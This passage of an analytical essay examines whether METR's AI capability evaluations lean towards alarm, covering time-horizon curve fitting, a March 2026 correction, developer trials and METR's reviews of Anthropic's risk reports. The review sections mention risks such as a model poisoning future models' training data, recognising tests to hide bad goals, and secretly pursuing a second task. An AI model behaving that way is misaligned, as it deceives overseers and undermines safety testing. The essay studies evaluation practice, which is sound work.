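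A computer finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a family of *n* similar tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. This stops a large family, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes, from dominating the result.

A few failures on very easy tasks can change the curve's estimate for very hard ones. METR's 2026 analysis recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

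Compared with METR's standard curve, other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% but can double their 80% horizons. The standard curve therefore makes the best models look more capable at the 50% level and less capable at the 80% level. *How to game the METR plot* points out a different effect in early 2025, however, when METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes although the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the curve. METR chose the curve before anyone could have known how it would affect Opus 4.6's result, so a wish to exaggerate that model's ability can't explain the choice.

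Outsiders can check this part of the work because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, which critics have used. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is one outside re-analysis, and a statistician who does some work with METR replied that the re-analysis had calculated the 80% horizon correctly. Publishing the data also makes errors easier to find, such as the fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. But anyone who reuses the data has to accept METR's task lengths and scores.

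### Drawing the trend

To find the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which depends heavily on the starting year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours in the January 2026 results, so it would take roughly five more doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time for five doublings |
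|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 32 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 22 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 15 months |

Someone who believes in acceleration will naturally prefer the last row, but preferring the first row isn't neutral either, since a long average could hide a real change. AI companies have recently trained models much more intensively to carry out long sequences of actions. Kwa and colleagues thought this might explain the faster growth since 2024, and that it might be a one-time gain.

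METR has qualified each figure. The 196-day estimate reuses the old results for the earliest models, which METR did not retest. The 131-day estimate comes from a somewhat different set of models than the 165-day figure it replaced. In the 2025 paper, METR found that models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but said any forecast based on them would not be robust. There were only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025.

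METR's headline in 2025 used the slow estimate, a doubling time of seven months. In 2026 it published estimates for all three time windows, which is the best available safeguard, but the post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* put the fastest one in its title. The post treated that rate as a sign that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away, while also saying that growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027.

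The 50% success rate in the headline is also a choice. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter, so a chart of those would have looked much less impressive. The doubling time would have been almost the same, at 204 days instead of 207. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

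### When a timing error changes the doubling time

Suppose the best model's horizon rises from one hour to eight hours in a year. It has then doubled three times, or once every four months. But if the tasks listed at eight hours really take people four, the horizon rose only to four hours, so it doubled twice, or once every six months.

If METR has overstated every task length by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. If every length is double the true one, a measured rise from one hour to eight was really a rise from half an hour to four, which is still three doublings. A common factor *k* cancels out, because *kh*₂/*kh*₁ = *h*₂/*h*₁.

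This is why METR has more confidence in the trend than in any single model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the true horizons were all half as long as measured, AI would reach a one-month horizon only about seven months later. If the true doubling time were twice as long as estimated, it would get there almost five years later.

An uneven error does more damage to trends that cover a short period. METR's estimates rise from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or roughly 13 doublings. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half as long, one of those doublings would vanish, and the doubling time since 2019 would grow from 196 days to about 212. There are only six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so the same error would lengthen the doubling time since 2023 from 131 days to about 155. (These calculations use only the first and last models, while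 METR fits a line to all of them.)

Small biases could also compound. If an evaluator unconsciously inflated a new model's horizon by 10% at each of five steps, the result would be about 1.6 times (1.1⁵) the true value. At a doubling time of 131 days, the model would appear three months ahead of its true position. But if the evaluator did this to every new model, every point would be too high by the same factor and the doubling time would still be right. A constant belief in fast progress can therefore make models look more capable than they are, but it can't make the trend steeper unless its influence grows over time.

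### The technical criticisms

Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis object to using human time as a measure of difficulty. One of METR's tasks is to write payment-processing software from a 3,000-word specification, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to do it. Marcus and Davis find it strange to rank such a task on a single scale of hours and then judge an AI system by the task length at which it gets half the tasks right.

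METR accepts that human time is a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model. It still accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in models' average success on METR's tasks. But it can fail badly on other tasks, such as ordinary computer use, where models have a short horizon. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives an example in the other direction: AI systems can quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. A team of committed sceptics would have had the same problem if they had used human time.

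Nathan Witkin's harshest criticism in *Against the METR graph* is of the human timings. METR recruited most of the people it timed through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful timings per task. It also paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. When METR compared hired engineers with the maintainers of one of its own software projects, the maintainers fixed problems 5 to 18 times faster. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a hired engineer 81.

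The effect of the pay is less clear than Witkin suggests. METR also paid bonuses for success and speed, and Kwa and colleagues thought the scheme gave people an incentive to guess or give up so they could move on to a more profitable task. The comparison with the maintainers is more serious, but what it shows depends on the question being asked. A model usually starts a project without knowing its history, like a hired engineer, and the models' results fit the hired engineers' times better. Someone who wants to know whether AI could replace an experienced employee should use the maintainers' times, which would give a far shorter horizon.

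Witkin also denies that the timing errors cancel out. Specialists might finish long tasks much faster than METR's recruits but save little time on short ones. The true lengths would then be closer together, and the doubling time would be longer, as in the example of the eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the trend held when they changed every task length by a random factor, but that test doesn't detect an error that grows with task length. METR has since confirmed that its confidence intervals leave out timing errors, so this objection stands.

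His estimate that models may have seen many of the tasks in training has held up less well. He calculated that almost two-thirds of the tasks in METR's largest collection carried some risk of this, and that about a third had public solutions. METR later counted public solutions for 28 (18%) of the 157 tasks it now uses from that collection. When it left out all public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. Even if that is right, a headline figure shouldn't depend so much on so few tasks.

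Witkin goes too far in claiming that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the chart. His points justify great caution about the number of hours, but they can't easily explain why earlier models failed almost every task longer than a few seconds and later ones complete tasks lasting hours. One reader replied that he should predict how much the timings would change with different people and different pay, so that METR or another group could test the prediction. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) for its main track, but reviewers don't time the tasks again.

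Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, accepts the trend but doubts that it applies to ordinary work. METR rated its longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing conditions or mistakes that can't be undone. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Newman adds that AI may improve at different speeds in different fields, just as wind turbines have become cheaper more slowly than transistors.

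METR has partly answered Newman. Models did worse on its messier tasks but improved on them just as quickly. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. This makes it unlikely that the fast growth is peculiar to METR's own tasks. But exam questions also have clear right answers, so Newman's doubt about really messy work remains. The same doubt would apply to any evaluator who needed a computer to mark the answers.

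Who the evaluator is matters more for the 26 long tasks without measured human times. METR could ask engineers from outside its network to do these tasks, without telling them how any model had performed. This would be expensive, because one attempt at each task would take at least 208 hours of skilled work in total if METR's estimates are right, and many attempts would fail. But measured times would replace the estimates that an evaluator's expectations could most easily influence, and would answer much of Witkin's criticism.

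## Do the published results lean towards alarm?

METR publishes reassuring results as well as alarming ones, and some of the reassuring ones weaken the case that AI is about to build its own successors. But METR's 50% time horizon leans more towards alarm, because most of the errors that METR has found or suspects in it make the newest models seem more capable than they are.

### What each accusation predicts

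If a belief in danger biased METR's work, later corrections should mostly lower its figures. If closeness to the companies biased it, later evidence should show risks that METR had played down. An unbiased evaluator would still make mistakes, but they should go in both directions.

Corrections are hard to interpret because people tend to check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. Researchers who expected rapid progress might search for the bug behind a low score but accept a high one. The mistakes they caught themselves would then mostly be ones that had made models look weak, and outsiders would have to catch the rest. It therefore helps to know who found a mistake as well as whether it had made models look weaker or stronger.

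An unintentional flaw can also produce a series of errors in one direction. For example, overestimating how long tasks take humans would raise every time horizon based on those estimates.

### The developer trials

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known result against alarm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it covered 246 tasks done by 16 experienced contributors to open-source projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI tools for it. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would probably have used AI mainly where they expected it to help. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

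METR's staff were surprised. The best models of the time could already solve 40–52% of the problems in a leading programming benchmark by themselves.

The trial may have understated how useful AI was. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admitted withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also left out large, open-ended projects, where AI might have saved more time.

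METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks. When METR (2026) reported the results in February, AI appeared to help:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
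| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

An 18% saving in time makes a developer about 1.22 times as fast (1 / 0.82). But both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, and METR considered the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they couldn't easily tell how long each task had taken.

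METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. Critics are right to watch adjustments like this, because they move the result towards what METR's staff worry about, but in this case the developers themselves supplied the reason for the adjustment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of METR's data, uses assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high speed-up, and its overall estimate is still only about 20%.

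METR's wording varied more than its numbers. In the February post, it called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up had grown. But in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR said the data suggested "material acceleration" from recent models, before explaining why the method had become unreliable. This resembles Marcus's complaint that METR's publicity is less careful than its research.

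### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

METR's next study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), gave readers a reason to discount high scores, including METR's own. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests check whether each proposed solution works. Four people who maintain three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to see whether they would accept them. METR didn't tell them whether a human or an AI had written the code.

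Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After a similar adjustment to the automated test scores, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. Roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests weren't good enough to accept. Some had poor style, some broke other parts of the software, and some didn't fix the original problem.

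Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to write. Both choices made the models look better, but they are defensible, and METR also published the unadjusted figures.

METR didn't claim that models couldn't write acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a rejected solution. The problems were also small, since the human solutions changed an average of 17 lines. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reported the finding as a challenge to a benchmark that AI companies regularly cite.

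This also challenges the time horizon, which METR bases mostly on automated scoring. On five-hour tasks, a model with a five-hour horizon might produce work a manager would accept much less than half the time. The study provides weaker evidence on whether the trend is too steep. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones, but when METR kept only the leading models, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

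### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

In September 2026 Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) addressed the belief that critics attribute to METR. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* presents a model of when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. The authors call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed one:

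*return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1*

The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for comparing models, and take the last quantity to be about 6.5. The middle quantity therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each one-point rise in the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

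Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest about 9%. The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6, so the loop isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the paper suggests the loop is getting stronger, and doesn't rule out such acceleration in the near future.

The paper's own sources could have supported a more alarming result. One estimate it lists puts algorithmic progress at ten times a year. If everything else stayed the same, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

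The result is therefore fragile. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill, who both work at METR, acknowledged in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR supported the paper financially and Constellation hosted the work, although most of the nine authors are at universities. Despite these close ties to the network, the authors concluded that the feared process had not begun.

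### Two reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments are a better test of leniency. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered the risk "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed. METR also agreed, fully or mostly, that the model added little risk through any of eight possible routes, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

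METR was less satisfied with the reasoning and found significant problems in Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes. It was also unsure about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, since the model might recognise a test and behave better. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

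Some of METR's judgements relied on private evidence. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften its criticisms. For example, METR had found a significant problem in Anthropic's account of whether its training rewarded power-seeking, but downgraded it to a minor one after receiving more information. Outsiders can't tell whether that information justified the change or METR was being lenient.

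In one private answer, Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a second task was flawed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but more inclined to expect undetected errors elsewhere in Anthropic's report.

In May, METR was harsher about another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought that the argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before automating all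 of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

METR's reviews are better evidence against a bias towards alarm than against leniency. Both times, METR had a good opportunity to call the risk high but accepted Anthropic's conclusion. It did publicise a counting error, which it had little reason to do if it was determined to protect the company. But a company probably cares more about the conclusion than about criticism of the supporting argument.

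METR's demanding standard for evidence of safety can still look like alarmism. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who helped build METR's tasks defends a similar standard despite being sceptical of predictions of AI doom. The contributor thinks people who call something safe need airtight proof, while their opponents need only establish reasonable doubt. A reader who prefers the opposite burden of proof will find METR's reviews too pessimistic even if every factual claim in them is correct.

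### The correction of March 2026

The clearest error in METR's published measurements leaned towards alarm. Until 3 March 2026, METR's program chose the curve for each model by how well it fitted the model's results, minus a penalty proportional to β², where β is the steepness of the curve. Statisticians often use such penalties, called regularisation, to keep a curve from fitting random noise, but this one made all the curves slightly too shallow.

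If a strong model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, and METR has few longer tasks to test it on, a curve with β = 1 reaches 50% at 16 hours. With β = 0.8, the curve falls more slowly and reaches 50% at 4 × 4^(1/0.8), or about 22.6 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 20% of four-minute tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from one minute to about 42 seconds. The penalty therefore tended to make strong models look stronger and weak ones weaker, which exaggerated the progress between them.

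When METR removed the penalty's effect, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The upward trend remained, because even a full 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, and there were about six and a half doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. That loss would lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to about 138. The penalty had also made 80% horizons too short, so the correction generally raised them. This makes deliberate exaggeration unlikely, although METR's headlines use the 50% figure.

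METR disclosed the mistake in stages. The update log on its time-horizon page has a one-line entry for 3 March that mentions a "regularization mistake" but not its size or direction. METR also announced the correction in a thread on X. On 20 March it published a fuller explanation by Alexander Barry on its website, with the faulty formula and a search for similar problems.

Barry doesn't say in the explanation who found the mistake. If METR's own staff did, they corrected an error that favoured the result critics say METR wants. If an outsider did, that would be a good argument for publishing data and code, but weaker evidence that METR checks high results as carefully as low ones.

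Barry found more reasons to think the 50% horizons of the newest models were too high. When he adjusted for errors in the task lengths, four different curves gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of roughly seven to eight hours instead of the published twelve. Leaving out the public tasks as well reduced it to a little over five hours. He warned readers not to rely too heavily on these numbers. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than a professional would in their usual job.

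These errors have a plausible technical cause. Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of METR's task collection, so few longer tasks constrained the curve and the estimate depended heavily on its shape. Anyone using the same tasks and curve would have had the same problem. METR's limited effort to get the best out of each model could make its figures too low. But for Opus 4.6, the documented errors give more reason to lower the published figure than to raise it.

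### How METR's results compare with other measurements

Several outsiders have used METR's own data to reach different conclusions. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the longest tasks on which a model succeeds more often than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. On that trend, models would draw level with humans around 2026 or 2027, though the estimate is very uncertain.

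METR could have promoted this far more dramatic trend, but by the author's account it has generally played down the data on how often people fail. It had good reason to, because its pay scheme may have encouraged people to guess or give up, which would make them seem less reliable and the AI models better by comparison. Another re-analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable statistical models fitted METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

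Such re-analyses can expose a poor formula or a hasty forecast, but checking the human times takes measurements that don't depend on METR's data.

Scores on Epoch's index have risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. This supports METR's finding that progress has been regular, but it doesn't show that a particular model can do twelve-hour tasks, because the index isn't measured in hours. Epoch also shares some of METR's social circle and potential biases, even where the two use different data.

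ARC Prize is further removed, since it uses its own reasoning puzzles and its founders came from outside the AI safety network. Rapid progress on those puzzles would be good independent evidence that models were improving quickly. But a model could become much better at them without becoming much better at software engineering, so ARC Prize can't check METR's estimates in hours either.

The companies' own figures are independent of METR's data and often more dramatic. Cunningham and colleagues compare two surveys. Technical workers in METR's survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain when it released Claude Mythos Preview. The surveys covered different people, and Anthropic's staff may really have benefited more. Both also rely on self-reported productivity, which METR's first trial showed can be quite unreliable.

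Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses internal data to argue that AI is already speeding up AI development, and says that full recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The company has a commercial reason to advertise how productive its models are. But its claims make it hard to argue that the evaluators invented the idea of rapid acceleration, or that they consistently give higher numbers than everyone else.

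METR's staff have also underestimated AI progress at times. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee wrote that their own January 2026 forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative a month later. The employee was judging progress partly by METR's time-horizon estimates, before the March correction lowered those for recent models. If the earlier estimates were too high, they could have made a reasonable forecast look too conservative.

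### Counting the results

The results lean slightly away from alarm if each of them counts once:

| METR result | Direction | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 developer trial | Away from alarm | At least one participant held back tasks suited to AI |
| Follow-up developer trial | Towards alarm | The data can't exclude a speed-up of zero |
| January 2026 revision of time horizons | Towards alarm | The mix of tasks changed |
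| Study of code that passes tests | Away from alarm | Models had only one attempt |
| March 2026 correction | Away from alarm | The original error had pointed towards alarm |
| March 2026 review of Anthropic | Away from alarm | METR relied partly on private evidence |
| May 2026 review of Anthropic | Towards alarm | METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion |
| Cunningham and colleagues' paper | Away from alarm | A higher estimate of algorithmic progress could reverse it |

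Five results point away from alarm and three towards it. Eight tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 73% of the time, so the count is no evidence of a preference either way. Even this calculation gives the count too much weight, because the results aren't independent and differ greatly in importance. Including METR's November 2026 findings on Anthropic would move the balance back towards alarm.

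The labels are also debatable. Someone who thinks METR is honest will count the March correction in its favour because METR lowered its own figures, while a critic will count it against METR because the figures had been too high.

More fundamentally, the table contains only reported values, and detecting bias requires some idea of the true ones. An unbiased evaluator will publish many alarming results if AI is improving very quickly, and an evaluator with an even mix of results could still be exaggerating if AI is improving slowly.

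Nobody outside METR can count the results it hasn't published. METR warns readers not to treat its time-horizon page as a complete record. As of the May 2026 update, the page had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. That rule is sensible, but staff members' beliefs could affect the record if they find it easier to be confident in a high estimate than a low one.

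## What does METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic show?

On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because it was using AI to do the research. If believing in AI self-improvement makes METR more likely to find it, this report should show that bias. The test scores support the faster pace fairly well. Readers have to rely much more on METR's judgement for the explanation, because Anthropic removed most of the relevant evidence from the public version.

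### How METR investigated

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change came from AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down.

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, counts of code written, figures for spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to the METR passages Mowshowitz quotes, the interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance but excluded particularly sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

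Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, collecting data, analysing it and giving feedback. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration. It could hardly have managed without their help, since an outsider can easily misread a company's training records. But if the researchers had misunderstood Anthropic's progress, METR could have adopted their mistake without anyone intending to mislead it.

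METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material, which they did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The rise in test scores

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

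Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It makes sense that this range is wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't account for the possibility that the index itself is misleading.

METR gives reasons why the estimated speed-up could be too high or too low. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow. If its normal rate was 12.5 points a year, a rise of 19 points would be a speed-up of only about 1.5 times. But some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects were growing.

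The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic's previous estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was a 1.7-times speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

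Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. The difference matters because a single jump needn't speed up the following year's progress. For now, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the scores that best distinguish a single jump from a lasting speed-up, but they can repeat many of the tests if Anthropic releases the models.

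Once the scores and dates are fixed, a belief in self-improvement can hardly affect the 1.9 figure, because a sceptic who fitted the same lines to the same scores would get the same answer. Such a belief could more easily affect the choice of October 2025 as the turning point, and anyone who picks a turning point by looking at a graph will tend to find a larger change than really occurred.

### Why the 80% figure depends more on belief

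METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's old pace counts as 1 and its new pace as 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. METR therefore had to estimate how quickly Anthropic would have progressed without AI helping its researchers, which nobody can observe.

METR reached its estimate partly by ruling out other explanations. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, METR argues that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. This reasoning works only if METR thought of every plausible cause and judged correctly how long each one's effects would last.

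METR also says that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since then. This fits a little awkwardly with a single faster rate from October 2025 onwards. If AI's contribution kept growing while the overall pace stayed the same, the contribution from other causes must have shrunk at about the same rate. That may have happened, since researchers eventually use up the easy gains from a breakthrough. Or the pace may have been rising all year, with too few models to show it clearly.

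The staff's own accounts are more direct evidence that AI is responsible, but they are hard to interpret. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

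METR had already seen how much such answers depend on the question. In its survey of technical workers earlier in the year, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR gave several reasons to doubt even these figures, including that its own staff gave lower answers. An organisation eager to show that AI was transforming research would have emphasised the number 12 far more.

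Even an accurate productivity figure wouldn't show how much faster the models improve, because research also needs computing power. Suppose the pace of progress follows a simple formula:

*pace = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)*

Here *a* is the importance of researchers' work relative to computing power. For AI to raise Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.67, through researchers' work alone, they would have to become 1.67^(1/*a*) times as productive. That is about 2.8 times if work and computing power matter equally (*a* = 1/2), and about 4.6 times if work counts for only a third (*a* = 1/3). Someone who thinks computing power is the main limit on progress will therefore find the 80% figure harder to believe than someone who thinks researchers' work is, even if they agree about how much AI helps each researcher.

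Prior beliefs also affect how people interpret the interviews. Suppose Anthropic's staff would be twice as likely to say what they said if AI was the main cause of the acceleration. Someone who was 80% sure that it was should become 89% sure. Someone who started at 30% should rise only to 46%, and would still think another explanation more likely. Neither has made a mistake. More evidence would normally bring them closer together, but Anthropic redacted most of it.

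| Finding | Main evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rising 1.9 times as fast | Anthropic's index, including three unreleased models | Scores of released models |
| Training compute not the cause | Anthropic's private compute records | Very little |
| About 80% of the acceleration due to AI | METR's judgement of mostly redacted evidence | The part of the argument that METR could publish |
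| No major obstacle seen for the next 12 months | Private data on algorithms, compute and training data | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

METR is not confident about the last finding either. Its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Did the result surprise METR?

Mowshowitz wrote that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and METR's text largely supports him. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably to compensate. It says most of the staff who worked on the project now believe the pace has roughly doubled, although considerable disagreement remains within the team.

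This shows that METR had reason to be surprised. Numerical forecasts written down in August would be better evidence of what each person expected, because people easily misremember how surprised they were.

Some earlier writing by METR's staff does survive. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagreed with him. Kwa also disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had.

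Kwa did not quite predict METR's conclusion. In the formula above, with labour and compute equally important, doubling researchers' output would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

Forecasters elsewhere in the network were more cautious. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. After the announcement, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff as useful as if they all worked four times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year was also well below METR's central estimate, though METR doesn't rule out 1.3.

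These people take recursive self-improvement very seriously, yet they did not assume that it was well under way. That counts against the idea that taking it seriously makes people see acceleration everywhere.

Researchers who find what they expected may stop checking too soon, whereas an unexpected result usually makes them look for a mistake. Surprise therefore helps guard against this kind of bias, but the result may still contain an honest error that the checking missed. If METR had good reasons to think a large acceleration unlikely, those reasons still count, and readers should move their own estimates only part of the way to METR's figure.

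The surprise is also more reassuring about the 1.9 figure than about the 80%. METR's staff may not have expected progress to double in 2026, but when they saw that it had, they were already watching for AI as the explanation. METR's August funding announcement listed tracking recursive self-improvement among the projects the new money would pay for.

### The evaluator in job talks

METR disclosed that one of its evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. This is a conflict of interest, but it is hard to say which result it would favour. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors might well have welcomed independent evidence that it was progressing twice as fast. But the same evidence suggested that Anthropic had underestimated a danger and might have to tighten its security sooner.

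An applicant who wanted to please the company might be more tempted to avoid arguments, such as by not pressing for missing data or by accepting a redaction too easily. Readers couldn't detect that from the published numbers. How much it matters also depends on how much the person contributed to the parts of the report that relied most on judgement.

### The review of Anthropic's August report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but probably less than twice as fast as without AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident about this because its most concrete tests were now too easy to measure further improvement.

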